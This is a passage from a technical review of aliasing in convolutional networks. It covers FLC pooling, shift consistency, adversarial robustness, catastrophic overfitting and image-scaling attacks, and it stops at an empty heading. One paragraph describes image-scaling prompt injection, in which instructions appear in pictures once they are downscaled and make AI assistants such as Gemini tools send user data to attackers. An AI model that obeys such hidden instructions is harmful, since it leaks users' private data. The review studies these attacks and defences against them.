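| ResNet-18 | 69.56 | 69.16 | 69.53 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.85 | 77.13 | 77.12 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.25 | 78.16 | 78.11 |
| Wide-ResNet-50-2 | 78.29 | 79.67 | 79.68 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 71.36 | 66.81 | 66.83 |

These figures come from the 2023 version, and the abstract of the 2025 revision likewise describes accuracy as similar to that of the original networks. This understates the loss for MobileNet-v2, which was 4.5 points. The comparison is also weak because the original networks used ready-made PyTorch weights, while the others were newly trained, with one run per entry. Differences in training could explain some of the gains and losses.

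FLC pooling and ASAP are easier to compare with each other, and their accuracies differ by 0.37 points in ResNet-18 and by at most 0.05 in the other four networks. Either ringing seems to do little harm to accuracy on ordinary pictures, or ASAP's extra blur lowers accuracy about as much as the reduced ringing raises it.

Grabinski and colleagues also tested whether FLC pooling discards too much detail. They added a parallel path that subsampled the high frequencies and combined the result with the pooled map. In an adversarially trained network, this raised accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 84.8% to 85.4%, but each training epoch took about 30% longer. Using the unfiltered map in the parallel path gave the same gain with almost no extra time. Both versions reintroduce aliasing, and neither improved robustness to attacks, so Grabinski and colleagues kept the design without the parallel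 path.

FLC pooling adds no trainable weights and no settings to tune. In single-step adversarial training on CIFAR-10, it increased the time per pass from 27.3 to 34.5 seconds, or by 26%. (*Fix your downsampling ASAP!* later refers to a doubling of training time. That figure probably includes the cost of adversarial training itself, since ordinary training without FLC pooling took 14.6 seconds.)

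Grabinski and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with four GPUs and found no measurable difference in time between FLC pooling and strided convolution. Both took about 43 minutes per pass with 12 image-loading processes and 18 minutes with 72. Because adding loading processes sped up training so much, the GPUs must have spent much of their time waiting for data, which could hide the time taken by the Fourier transforms. The test shows that FLC pooling is practical at this scale, but it may still require more computation than strided convolution.

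### Consistency under shifts

The CIFAR-10 test in which Grabinski and colleagues found no benefit from blur pooling also included FLC pooling. These are the full results, in percent:

| Downsampling | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.78 | 86.48 |
| Blur pooling | 95.04 | 86.19 |
| Adaptive blur pooling | 94.97 | 91.47 |
| FLC pooling | 94.66 | 94.46 |

FLC pooling reduced the share of shifts that changed the prediction from 13.5% to 5.5%, while adaptive blurring reduced it to 8.5%. FLC pooling lowered accuracy by only 0.12 points, less than the difference between two accuracies reported in the same paper for the original network, 94.78% and 95.08%.

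This is a large improvement, but the evidence comes from only one small network and one dataset. Blur pooling did better in other tests, so the gap between the two methods may be smaller elsewhere. *Frequency Pooling* provides some independent support, since F-pooling improved both accuracy and stability under shifts in its image classification experiments.

The same kind of filter reduced accuracy more in the ConvNeXt of *Alias-Free Convnets*, by 2.8 points, but adding an activation before the first stride recovered most of the loss. The effect on accuracy therefore depends on where a network downsamples its feature maps.

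### What FLC pooling leaves to the rest of the network

With FLC pooling, 5.5% of shifts still changed the prediction. One reason is that the following layers have to handle half-position shifts, and a ReLU is not equivariant to these even when the pooling works perfectly.

Adding more FLC pooling layers can't repair this. Once an activation has turned fine detail into a false coarse pattern, a later low-pass filter lets that pattern through along with the real ones.

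The treatment of borders also matters, because convolutions usually pad their input with zeros while FLC pooling joins opposite edges. Even a circular shift therefore changes which content lies at the border. A crop shift also brings in new pixels, which affect the whole map, as in AFC. In the small maps of a CIFAR-10 network, the components at the Nyquist limit may add to the instability. Nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes to the 5.5%.

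## Aliasing as a route for adversarial perturbations

Shifting a picture changes the aliases in its feature maps, and an attacker could also create aliases deliberately. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba propose that adversarial perturbations work partly in this way. The attacker adds a faint, fine pattern to the picture, a strided layer aliases it into coarse structure, and later layers process the result as part of the scene. This mechanism works in simple systems and in programs that resize pictures. It seems to be a smaller part of the problem in trained classifiers, because networks whose downsampling causes no aliasing are still easy to fool.

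### A strided edge detector

Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba illustrate the idea with a single stride-2 layer that computes a picture's horizontal gradient, which is the difference between neighbouring pixels in a row. Changing the pixels by up to 16 steps on the 0–255 colour scale leaves the picture looking much the same but makes the layer's output look completely different.

In one dimension, simple arithmetic is enough to construct such an attack. Output m of the layer is x[2m + 1] − x[2m]. To add an amount t[m] to this output, the attacker subtracts t[m]/2 from pixel 2m and adds t[m]/2 to pixel 2m + 1. For example, adding

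−1, 1, −1, 1, −2, 2, −2, 2

to the row adds the coarse pattern 2, 2, 4, 4 to the output. Each pair of changes sums to zero, so the average brightness of each pair of pixels stays the same.

The perturbation is a coarse pattern multiplied by alternating signs, which shifts its frequencies from near zero to near 1/2 cycle per pixel. The gradient then amplifies it, because taking the difference between neighbouring pixels multiplies the amplitude of a wave with frequency f by 2 sin(πf), which is 2 at a frequency of 1/2 but only 0.39 at 1/16. Subsampling folds the perturbation back to frequencies near zero, where it overlaps with the gradient of the photograph. Photographs consist mostly of low and middle frequencies, which the gradient weakens, so a faint perturbation can mask them.

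In two dimensions, the layer also discards every second row, and the attacker can change those rows without affecting the output. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba point out that this helps hide the attack. For instance, reversing the perturbation's sign in those rows turns vertical stripes into a fine checkerboard. They call the change to their picture imperceptible, although a regular ripple of this strength would be easy to see on a plain background.

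A low-pass filter before the subsampling removes most of such a perturbation. To create a wave at 1/16 cycle per pixel, the attacker adds a perturbation at 7/16, and the filter (1, 2, 1)/4 passes only 4% of its amplitude. The attacker can still add the coarse wave directly at 1/16. The gradient multiplies it by 0.39 at that frequency, compared with 1.96 at 7/16, so the same change in pixel values has about a fifth of the effect it would have at 7/16 without the filter.

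A layer that averages neighbouring pixels would not give the attacker this advantage. The example shows how aliasing can help an attacker, but finding out how much it helps requires measurements on trained networks.

### Resizing a picture before the model receives it

Most photographs are larger than the input a classifier accepts, so a program shrinks them first. In 2019, Xiao and colleagues showed that an attacker can exploit this step by altering a large picture so that it looks almost unchanged at full size but turns into a different picture when shrunk. A picture of a cat, for example, could reach the classifier as a picture of a dog.

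Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, traced the weakness to aliasing, which they call "targeted" in this case. A resizing program computes each new pixel as a weighted average of the original pixels under a kernel of width σ, then moves the kernel by β pixels, where β is the ratio of the old size to the new one. If both directions use the same values, the share of original pixels that affect the result is at most

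σ² / β².

The simplest method, nearest-neighbour scaling, copies single pixels, so σ is 1. When it shrinks a picture to a quarter of its width and height, only one pixel in 16 affects the output. An attacker can therefore control the whole output by changing only those pixels.

Quiring and colleagues tested this on 600 ImageNet photographs with the classifier VGG19 and three common software libraries, OpenCV, TensorFlow and Pillow. The shrunken pictures almost always received the class the attacker wanted, and the lowest success rate was 87%, for one method in Pillow. They also asked 36 people whether they could see the hidden picture in the full-size image. With OpenCV and TensorFlow, participants missed most of the attacks once the original was more than five times as wide and high as the shrunken version. With Pillow's two smoother methods, bilinear and bicubic scaling, they noticed every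 attack.

The difference lies in the kernels. OpenCV and TensorFlow kept theirs at a fixed width of 2 or 4 pixels for these methods, however much they shrank the picture. Pillow widens the kernel in proportion to the scaling ratio, so it acts as a low-pass filter matched to the new grid. The attacker then has to change so many pixels that the hidden picture becomes visible. (These results are for library versions released in 2019.)

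Filtered resizing is therefore the natural remedy. Besides Pillow's methods, Quiring and colleagues recommend area scaling, which gives each new pixel the average of all the original pixels it replaces. Traces of the attack can remain after area scaling and sometimes stop the classifier from recognising the original object, though they don't make it choose the attacker's class. A second remedy avoids this by taking each pixel that the resizing program would use and replacing it with the median of the surrounding pixels, leaving out others that the attacker could have targeted. A third option is detection. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) describes methods that reliably detected pictures altered to replace the entire shrunken image, even when the attacker knew about the detector.

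Protecting the resizing step doesn't protect the classifier behind it. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (2021) describes an attack that exploits weaknesses in both at once, using only the classifier's decisions, and finds most existing defences of the resizing step ineffective against it.

The weakness was later found in commercial AI assistants, where the hidden content can be written instructions instead of another picture. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (Trail of Bits, 2025) describes successful attacks on Google's Gemini command-line tool, web interface and API, as well as Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant and Genspark. Instructions that were invisible at full size appeared when the system shrank the picture, and in some cases the assistant followed them and sent the user's private data to the attacker. SecurityWeek noted that users of a command-line tool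 may never see the shrunken picture. In *Chameleon*, Zeeshan and Satti (2025) improved such pictures step by step using Gemini 2.5 Flash's responses. Their attacks succeeded 84.5% of the time, compared with 32.1% for pictures prepared without feedback.

Filtered resizing prevents the false patterns that aliasing creates, but it can still change a picture's meaning. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026) studies pictures whose hidden message a model reports at 64 × 64 pixels but not at 512 × 512. It shrinks them with a Lanczos filter, which causes little aliasing if its kernel widens with the scaling ratio. A coarse message masked by fine detail at full size can still emerge, because the filter removes that detail.

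Attackers have less freedom inside a classifier than they do with a resizing program. A classifier's strides are usually 2 and its kernels at least three weights wide, so nearly every value affects the result. The main exception is the 1 × 1 skip connection with a stride of 2, which uses only a quarter of the positions. Successful attacks on resizing programs therefore don't imply that the same mechanism explains attacks on trained networks.

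### Aliasing in adversarially trained networks

In *Aliasing and Adversarial Robust Generalization of CNNs*, Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper (2022) found that adversarially trained networks alias less, as might be expected if attacks exploit aliasing. Grabinski describes the same experiments at greater length in her thesis.

Their aliasing measure compares a strided convolution with an alias-free version of itself. They run the convolution with a stride of 2 and compute the Fourier transform of each resulting map, Sₖ. Then they run it with a stride of 1 and keep only the frequencies that the smaller map can represent, which gives the reference Rₖ. The measure is

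AM = (1/K) · Σₖ ‖Rₖ − Sₖ‖₁,

where K is the number of feature maps and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences over all frequencies. It is zero if nothing folds.

In one dimension, adding an alternating ripple of height e to a constant map raises the measure by e. Doubling every value in the map doubles the measure, even though the network's filtering hasn't changed. A network with smaller feature values therefore gets a lower score, which makes networks harder to compare. Ribeiro and Schön's relative measure avoids this problem but doesn't reflect how large the aliases are.

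The comparison covered two architectures for CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 and PreAct-ResNet-18. The adversarially trained networks came from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models. The baselines were two conventionally trained WideResNets and one conventionally trained PreAct-ResNet. Robustness was measured as accuracy under AutoAttack.

All the adversarially trained WideResNets were more robust and had much less aliasing in each of their four downsampling operations. Most of the adversarially trained PreAct-ResNets also had less aliasing in the first two of their three downsampling stages, but about as much as the conventional network in the last. Grabinski suggests that deep feature maps represent categories more than positions and may be harder to disturb through aliasing.

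Grabinski reports a significant negative correlation between aliasing and robustness for the WideResNets. Only two of these networks were conventional, so the correlation may largely reflect the difference between conventional networks and the others. The two conventional networks also differed in how much they aliased, yet neither had any robustness.

It is harder to establish whether aliasing makes networks vulnerable, so that adversarial training has to reduce it, or whether the reduction is a by-product of the training. Attacks often contain fine detail, so a network trained on them may learn to ignore fine detail for reasons unrelated to aliasing, which would leave less of it to alias. Grabinski considers aliasing one of the main causes of vulnerability, but some other experiments in the thesis make this doubtful.

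One of these experiments used small networks that were trained on handwritten digits and differed only in their downsampling. The figures are averages over three training runs.

| Downsampling | Training | Aliasing | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strided convolution | Conventional | 8.9 | 0% |
| Average pooling | Conventional | 18.5 | 0% |
| Max pooling | Conventional | 29.1 | 0% |
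| Strided convolution | Adversarial (FGSM) | 9.2 | 55% |
| Average pooling | Adversarial (FGSM) | 16.8 | 56% |
| Max pooling | Adversarial (FGSM) | 11.5 | 25% |

Adversarial training made the network with strided convolutions much more robust without reducing its aliasing. Among the adversarially trained networks, the one with average pooling had the most aliasing but was about as robust as the one with strided convolutions. Robustness varied greatly between runs, with standard deviations of up to 39 points, so the ranking of the three networks by robustness is uncertain. Still, the results suggest that robustness does not require less aliasing, since aliasing should otherwise have fallen in all three.

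Among robust networks, less aliasing also does not always go with higher accuracy under attack, as would be expected. A PreAct-ResNet-18 trained on PGD attacks had an aliasing score of 6.3 and kept 56% accuracy under PGD. Another training method gave a lower score, 4.0, but only 47% accuracy.

Grabinski also attacked a fully connected network, which has no convolutions or strides. After conventional training on the digits, it had no robustness to the standard attack either. It was less robust than a convolutional network under very small perturbations and more robust under somewhat larger ones, until both failed. Networks can therefore be vulnerable without aliasing. Convolution and subsampling may still influence what the perturbations look like, because those against the convolutional network were fine and spread over the whole picture, while those against the fully connected one formed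 blocks around the digit.

On CIFAR-10, attacks on conventional networks used low, middle and high frequencies, while attacks on robust networks used mostly low ones. Attackers would have to use low frequencies if they could no longer exploit aliasing, but also if the network ignored fine detail for any other reason, so this difference doesn't show whether the attacks on conventional networks exploit aliasing.

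### Alias-free pooling without adversarial training

A more direct test is to change the downsampling to reduce aliasing, then train the network in the usual way. If aliasing is a major cause of vulnerability, the network should have native robustness, meaning robustness without adversarial training.

Grabinski and colleagues did this with FLC pooling, which removes the frequencies that would alias. They trained a PreAct-ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and attacked it in three ways. All figures are accuracies in percent.

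| Attack | Original | FLC pooling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.08 | 94.66 |
| FGSM, L-infinity limit of 8/255 | 34.08 | 34.65 |
| PGD, L-infinity limit of 1/255 | 7.15 | 10.00 |
| PGD, L2 limit of 0.5 | 6.68 | 11.27 |

Changing each colour value by a single step still fooled the network on about 85% of the pictures. Grabinski and colleagues call the gains marginal and conclude that removing aliasing alone does not make a network robust. They attribute the remaining vulnerability to the very high-dimensional space in which networks separate the classes, and recommend combining alias-free pooling with adversarial training.

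*Fix your downsampling ASAP!* describes its results more optimistically, but the gains are small and vary between networks. The next table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy, averaged over five training runs, under APGD, the adaptive version of PGD. ASAP is FLC pooling with an added window that reduces ripples.

| Network | Original | FLC pooling | ASAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 72.49 | 74.17 | 75.06 |
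| WideResNet-50-2 | 69.36 | 66.30 | 71.24 |
| PreAct-ResNet-18 | 68.75 | 65.95 | 67.98 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 75.55 | 77.65 | 78.24 |

FLC pooling lowered robustness in two of the four networks, and ASAP lowered it in one. The paper reports that ASAP gained over 2.5 points in every network except PreAct-ResNet-18, but its figures show a gain of only 1.9 points for the WideResNet, about equal to the standard deviation between runs. The absolute accuracies are not comparable with those from the earlier test. The original PreAct-ResNet-18 kept 69% accuracy in this test and only 7% in the earlier one, so the attack was probably much weaker this time, although the training also differed.

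On ImageNet, the same methods gave almost no protection from APGD at a limit of 1/255. The five original networks classified 0.00% to 0.28% of the pictures correctly, compared with 0.26% to 1.26% with FLC pooling and 0.29% to 1.32% with ASAP.

Under the single-step attack FGSM, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 36.0% to 59.1% with FLC pooling and to 57.7% with ASAP. But the network with FLC pooling was only 0.5% accurate under APGD. Harmful perturbations of the permitted size therefore existed for nearly every picture, and FGSM's single step often failed to find them. Differences in training may also explain part of the gain over the original networks.

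### Anti-aliasing throughout the network

FLC pooling leaves the aliasing from activations in place. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba treated three sources of aliasing at once:

- Before each subsampling step, they blurred the feature map with a filter three to seven weights wide.
- They blurred before max pooling as well as after it.
- They applied each ReLU on a grid twice as fine, then filtered and subsampled the result.

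They also changed the ReLU itself. A ReLU that sets most of a map to zero changes it drastically and can create a lot of new detail. Their quantile ReLU limits this change:

QReLU(Z) = max(Z + max(−Z_q, 0), 0).

Z is a value in the feature map, and Z_q is the value below which a share q of the map lies, with q set to 0.4. For example, if 40% of a map lies below −0.3, the function adds 0.3 to every value and then sets the negative ones to zero. At least 60% of the values therefore change only by the added constant.

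The tests used VGG11 and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet (64 × 64 images). These are the accuracies of ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD. The attack strength is the L-infinity limit on the 0–255 pixel scale.

| Network | No attack | Strength 2 | Strength 4 | Strength 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.63 | 11.73 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| One blur at the input | 90.80 | 29.66 | 3.97 | 0.03 |
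| Anti-aliased throughout | 87.44 | 61.67 | 25.71 | 5.65 |
| Adversarially trained | 83.58 | 74.66 | 63.85 | 42.08 |
| Adversarially trained, first two blocks anti-aliased | 82.95 | 74.20 | 62.63 | 39.50 |

The increase in accuracy from 11.73% to 61.67% at strength 2 is the best evidence for the hypothesis, and is far larger than any increase FLC pooling achieved. At strength 8, however, the anti-aliased network kept only 5.65% accuracy, compared with 42.08% for the adversarially trained one. The anti-aliased network also lost 6 points of accuracy on unaltered pictures.

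The results on TinyImageNet were weaker. Anti-aliasing raised ResNet-50's accuracy under attack at strength 2 from 4.0% to 21.8%, but accuracy on unaltered pictures dropped from 66.6% to 48.5%. Adversarial training had higher accuracy both under attack (45.4%) and on unaltered pictures (55.6%), but it typically added 200% to 300% to the training time, while anti-aliasing usually added 10% to 30%.

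Most of the benefit came from the early layers. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba divided each network into five blocks and treated only the first two or three, which gave nearly the full robustness in all but one combination of network, dataset and attack. This agrees with Grabinski's finding that robust and conventional networks differ most in the aliasing of their earlier stages.

In VGG11, the blurs alone gave about as much robustness as the blurs and the quantile ReLU together. In ResNet-50 they gave significantly less, so the large gain in the table depends partly on the quantile ReLU. It makes the activation closer to linear, which reduces aliasing but also changes how the network responds to every perturbation, coarse or fine. Some of the gain may therefore be unrelated to aliasing.

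### How reliable the attacks were

These tests used only FGSM and 20-step PGD. Both follow the gradient of the loss, which may be close to zero or may point in a direction that increases the loss only for a very short distance. The attack then fails even if the permitted range contains a perturbation that would fool the network. AutoAttack is less vulnerable to this problem because one of its attacks doesn't use gradients.

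A much stronger attack should normally do much more damage, but in some of the L2 results it did only slightly more, which is a warning sign. In an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with two anti-aliased blocks, accuracy on TinyImageNet was 57.0% without an attack, 56.3% under an L2 FGSM attack of strength 2, and 54.4% when the attack was four times as strong. PGD lowered accuracy further, to 47.1% at the highest strength. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba write that both L2 attacks "appear completely beaten", but the attacks may have failed to find the network's weaknesses.

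FGSM failed to expose many weaknesses in the fully anti-aliased ResNet-50 trained without adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, this network kept 64.5% accuracy under the strongest L2 FGSM attack but only 14.4% under PGD with the same limit on perturbation size. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba emphasise that anti-aliasing beats adversarial training against L2 FGSM in three of their four combinations of network and dataset. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, however, adversarial training did better under the strongest L2 PGD attack, with 22.3% accuracy.

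They anticipated the concern that the gradients might be unusable, and reply that all the modifications are differentiable and behave the same way in training and testing, and that the networks could not have learned properly with unusable gradients. PGD can therefore be run with full knowledge of the defence.

This rules out some common problems, such as a defence that adds a step with no usable gradient. But successful training only requires useful gradients with respect to the weights, while an attack needs gradients with respect to the pixels that stay useful at every step. The L-infinity results are more believable than the L2 ones, because accuracy does fall towards zero as the attack gets stronger. Even so, AutoAttack might reduce the 61.67% accuracy considerably.

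### Adding anti-aliasing to adversarial training

Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba also combined anti-aliasing in the first two blocks with adversarial training, using batches in which half the images were unaltered and half were perturbed by L-infinity PGD.

The combination helped mainly against L2 attacks, which were not used in training. In ResNet-50, accuracy under the strongest L2 PGD attack rose from 22.3% to 38.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 26.3% to 47.1% on TinyImageNet. These gains are large, but they come from the tests in which the attacks' reliability is most in doubt.

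Under L-infinity PGD, anti-aliasing made little difference at strength 2 and reduced accuracy by 1.0 to 3.3 points at strength 8 in all four combinations. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba suggest that the modified networks have fewer possible solutions, and that ordinary adversarial training may overfit to the attack it uses. Another explanation is that adversarial training had already reduced the aliasing that matters, as the comparison of RobustBench models would suggest.

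### Blurring or removing aliasing

A blur can protect a network by removing part of the perturbation, even if it doesn't prevent aliasing. To separate the two effects, Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba included a network whose only change was a single blur at the input, with weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1.

On CIFAR-10, this blur provided a substantial part of the benefit. At strength 2, it raised ResNet-50's accuracy under PGD by 18 points, compared with 50 for full anti-aliasing. For VGG11, the gains were 9 and 24 points. On TinyImageNet, the single blur made almost no difference to ResNet-50 and slightly reduced VGG11's robustness. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba conclude that naive blurring is not enough.

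That conclusion is fair, but the comparison doesn't show that the rest of the benefit comes from removing aliasing. The fully anti-aliased network has many blurs and a different activation, and its lower accuracy on unaltered pictures suggests that it discards much more detail. A closer control would use equally strong blurs in places where they don't prevent aliasing.

Blurring should help less against attacks than against random noise. Random noise spreads its energy evenly over all frequencies, so removing the high ones removes most of it. The filter 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, applied in both directions, leaves only 7.5% of the energy. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) proves that when a network's first layer contains a low-pass filter with a kernel of width k, the energy of the random noise that passes through falls at least as fast as 1/k².

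An attacker can concentrate the perturbation in patterns that the same filter barely weakens, instead of spreading it evenly. The filter passes a uniform change in brightness at full strength and a slowly varying pattern almost unchanged. This may help explain why, in the CIFAR-10 tests, ASAP improved accuracy on pictures with random noise, fog and other common corruptions in all four networks, by 0.2 to 3.2 points, but had a less consistent effect on robustness to attacks.

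More recent work on filtering the input also suggests that smoothing alone does little against strong attacks. Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, repeatedly applied a bilateral filter, which averages neighbouring pixels only if their colours are similar and so preserves sharp edges. They used it in both training and testing, with an EfficientNet-B0 and CIFAR-10. These are the accuracies in percent, with an L-infinity limit of about 8/255 and an L2 limit of 0.51:

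| Treatment of the input | No attack | L-infinity attack | L2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| Bilateral filter | 69.0 | 1.0 | 11.9 |
| Random noise | 68.5 | 25.5 | 49.6 |
| Noise, then filter | 67.9 | 36.5 | 58.5 |

The filter alone gave almost no protection against the L-infinity attack, but it helped somewhat against the L2 attack. Combining it with noise gave a result 11 points better than noise alone. Stalder and colleagues argue that the two methods block different attacks. Filtering moves a perturbed picture back towards natural-looking ones, but this fails if the network's decision boundary lies very close to the original picture. Noise can then move the picture back across the boundary if the region of wrong answers is narrow.

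Random noise also makes gradients unreliable, which can make a defence look stronger than it is. When the attack averaged its gradients over many random draws of the noise, accuracy with noise and filter fell from 36.5% to 18.9%. Noise alone gave 12.0%, so the filter still helped. But a bilateral filter is not designed for any particular sampling grid, so this result is evidence that smoothing helps in general, not that removing aliasing does.

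## Alias-free pooling in adversarial training

In the main CIFAR-10 test by Grabinski and colleagues, networks with ordinary or blurred downsampling lost nearly all their robustness during single-step adversarial training, which uses FGSM and needs relatively little computation. A network with FLC pooling kept 36.69% accuracy under AutoAttack. A later replication confirmed the benefit at the same perturbation limit, but the method failed at twice that limit. Several remedies that leave the pooling unchanged now give more robustness, some with almost no extra computation.

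### How single-step training fails

Adversarial training attacks each batch of pictures before the network learns from it. FGSM needs one extra gradient computation per batch, while PGD needs one for each attack step. In Grabinski and colleagues' timings on CIFAR-10, an epoch (one pass through the training pictures) took 27.3 seconds with FGSM and 115.4 seconds with PGD. TRADES, a method that balances accuracy on ordinary and attacked pictures, took 219.4 seconds.

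Adversarial training with FGSM can lead to catastrophic overfitting. Partway through training, accuracy under PGD suddenly falls to near zero, while accuracy under FGSM stays high or even rises. A developer who tests the network only with FGSM would miss the failure.

In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) recorded such a collapse, in which accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. Pan repeated the training, saving the network every 25 batches, and found that most of the fall took only 75 batches. In a 100-batch interval that contained the collapse, accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. The directions of the FGSM and PGD perturbations, which had been similar, became unrelated.

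FGSM fails because it assumes the loss keeps rising in a straight line. Suppose changing a picture by t colour steps in the attack's direction adds t(8 − t) to the loss. The loss rises at first, so FGSM jumps the full 8 steps, where the added loss is back to zero. PGD moves 2 steps at a time and stops at 4, where the added loss is 16. A network whose loss curves this way resists FGSM, but its training examples are then hardly more difficult than unaltered pictures, so it stops learning to resist other attacks.

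Testing with a weak multi-step attack can also fail to reveal the collapse. After the collapse, Pan's network was 86% accurate under a PGD attack with three small steps, but one with ten steps fooled it on most pictures.

### Aliasing during the collapse

Grabinski and colleagues measured aliasing during FGSM training and found that it increased as robustness collapsed. They suspect that networks that overfit to fine detail are less robust, because aliasing can turn fine perturbations into coarse structure. If so, a network that downsamples without aliasing should behave better when trained on FGSM attacks.

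The timing is consistent with this explanation, but the collapse could also have increased the aliasing. *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues, 2022) found that FGSM perturbations contained mostly low frequencies before a collapse and shifted towards high frequencies afterwards. This shift would add fine detail that can alias, whatever caused the collapse.

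A rise in aliasing could still be a useful sign that training should stop. Early stopping usually tests the network after each epoch with a multi-step attack on a small set of images, and ends training when accuracy falls below a chosen threshold. In their study of aliasing in robust networks, Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper proposed stopping when aliasing increases instead. Measuring aliasing doesn't require a multi-step attack.

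### Results on CIFAR-10

Grabinski and colleagues trained a PreAct-ResNet-18 and the much wider WideResNet-28-10 with FGSM at an L-infinity limit of 8/255. They then tested both at the same limit with FGSM, AutoAttack and a strong version of PGD, which took 50 steps from each of ten random starting points. These are the accuracies of the PreAct-ResNet-18 in percent:

| Downsampling | No attack | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
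|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.81 | 90.37 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Original, early stopping | 82.88 | 61.71 | 11.82 | 3.76 |
| Blur pooling | 86.24 | 78.36 | 1.33 | 0.06 |
| Adaptive blur pooling | 90.35 | 77.39 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Wavelet pooling | 85.02 | 64.16 | 12.13 | 5.92 |
| FLC pooling | 84.81 | 58.25 | 38.41 | 36.69 |

The network with FLC pooling had the lowest accuracy under FGSM but by far the highest under the stronger attacks. In the other networks, high accuracy under FGSM was a symptom of the collapse.

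The wide network gave a similar result. FLC pooling reached 38.37% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the original downsampling and all three alternatives stayed below 0.1%. Early stopping worked much better here, reaching 28.54%, but its success depends on when the collapse occurs and on a hand-chosen threshold.

AutoAttack's perturbations against the original network contained a lot of fine detail, while those against the network with FLC pooling changed the coarse structure of the picture. This fits the idea that FLC pooling blocks one way that fine perturbations can affect the network, but attacks on robust networks tend to use low frequencies anyway.

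FLC pooling made an epoch 1.26 times as long as plain FGSM training, compared with 4.23 times for PGD. PGD training was slightly more robust, at 40.35% against 38.41%. (The paper's table of training times labels these figures as AutoAttack accuracies, but 38.41% is the PGD result in its main table, so the comparison probably uses PGD throughout.)

### Other datasets

The same pattern appeared on CINIC-10, a larger set of small images in the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. Accuracy under PGD was 36.28% with FLC pooling, 27.55% with early stopping, and below 2% for the original network and the other pooling methods. With FLC pooling, accuracy was higher under AutoAttack, at 49.61%, although AutoAttack includes a stronger version of PGD and should lower accuracy at least as much. Grabinski and colleagues suggest that AutoAttack's settings are better suited to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

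On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, no network collapsed, and the differences were small:

| Downsampling | No attack | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.92 | 15.41 | 11.13 |
| Blur pooling | 52.68 | 16.81 | 12.43 |
| Adaptive blur pooling | 52.08 | 18.68 | 6.05 |
| Wavelet pooling | 55.08 | 18.36 | 13.76 |
| FLC pooling | 54.66 | 19.83 | 15.40 |

FLC pooling beat the original network by 4.3 points under AutoAttack but beat wavelet pooling by only 1.6. Under the L2 version of AutoAttack, wavelet pooling did slightly better than FLC pooling, with 27.51% against 26.30%. Most of FLC pooling's large advantage on CIFAR-10 therefore seems to come from preventing the collapse.

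Grabinski and colleagues attribute the stability on CIFAR-100 to the harder task, which delays catastrophic overfitting. Their training settings may also matter, because they used a maximum learning rate of 0.01 instead of 0.2. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues, however, saw a collapse on CIFAR-100 even at a limit of 6/255.

Grabinski and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with FLC pooling on ImageNet, with attacks limited to 4/255, and compared it with published networks of the same type. Its accuracy under attack was 27.29%, versus 26.24% for an earlier single-step method by Wong and colleagues and 34.96% for the best network trained with a multi-step attack. On unaltered pictures, it was about 8 points more accurate than Wong and colleagues' network.

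The ResNet-50 result is weaker evidence than the CIFAR-10 results. There was no matching ResNet-50 without FLC pooling, so other differences in training could explain the gains. It is also unclear which attack produced the 27.29%, because the table has AutoAttack in its caption but PGD in its column heading. The competing results come from RobustBench, which uses AutoAttack, so the comparison unfairly favours FLC pooling if its figure is for PGD.

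### How much the results vary between runs

Catastrophic overfitting doesn't happen in every training run, so a single run per method can be misleading. *Fix your downsampling ASAP!* repeated FGSM training three times for each network on CIFAR-10. It also tested ASAP, the version of FLC pooling with reduced ringing. The table shows the average accuracy under PGD at 8/255, with the standard deviation:

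| Network | Original | FLC pooling | ASAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 21.14 ± 14.88 | 32.23 ± 0.68 | 32.65 ± 0.59 |
| Wide-ResNet-50-2 | 23.36 ± 16.35 | 29.69 ± 11.81 | 37.62 ± 0.24 |
| PreAct-ResNet-18 | 32.52 ± 0.35 | 33.15 ± 0.19 | 33.20 ± 0.14 |

The original PreAct-ResNet-18 didn't collapse, although it was trained with the same number of epochs, batch size, learning rate and perturbation limit as in the 2022 experiment, where it fell to 0.16%. Both alternatives improved on it by less than one percentage point.

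The other two original networks have large standard deviations, as would be expected if one run in three had collapsed. For ResNet-18, two runs near 32% and one near zero would produce the reported figures. If so, the two runs that did not collapse were about as robust as those with FLC pooling. FLC pooling also had an unstable result in the wide network, where two runs near 38% and one near 13% would fit the reported figures.

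ASAP was stable in all three networks, but three runs per network are too few to show that it reliably prevents a collapse. The paper gives no AutoAttack results for this test. The PGD attack may also have been weak, because it did slightly less damage to the original PreAct-ResNet-18 than FGSM did.

### An explanation based on easy features

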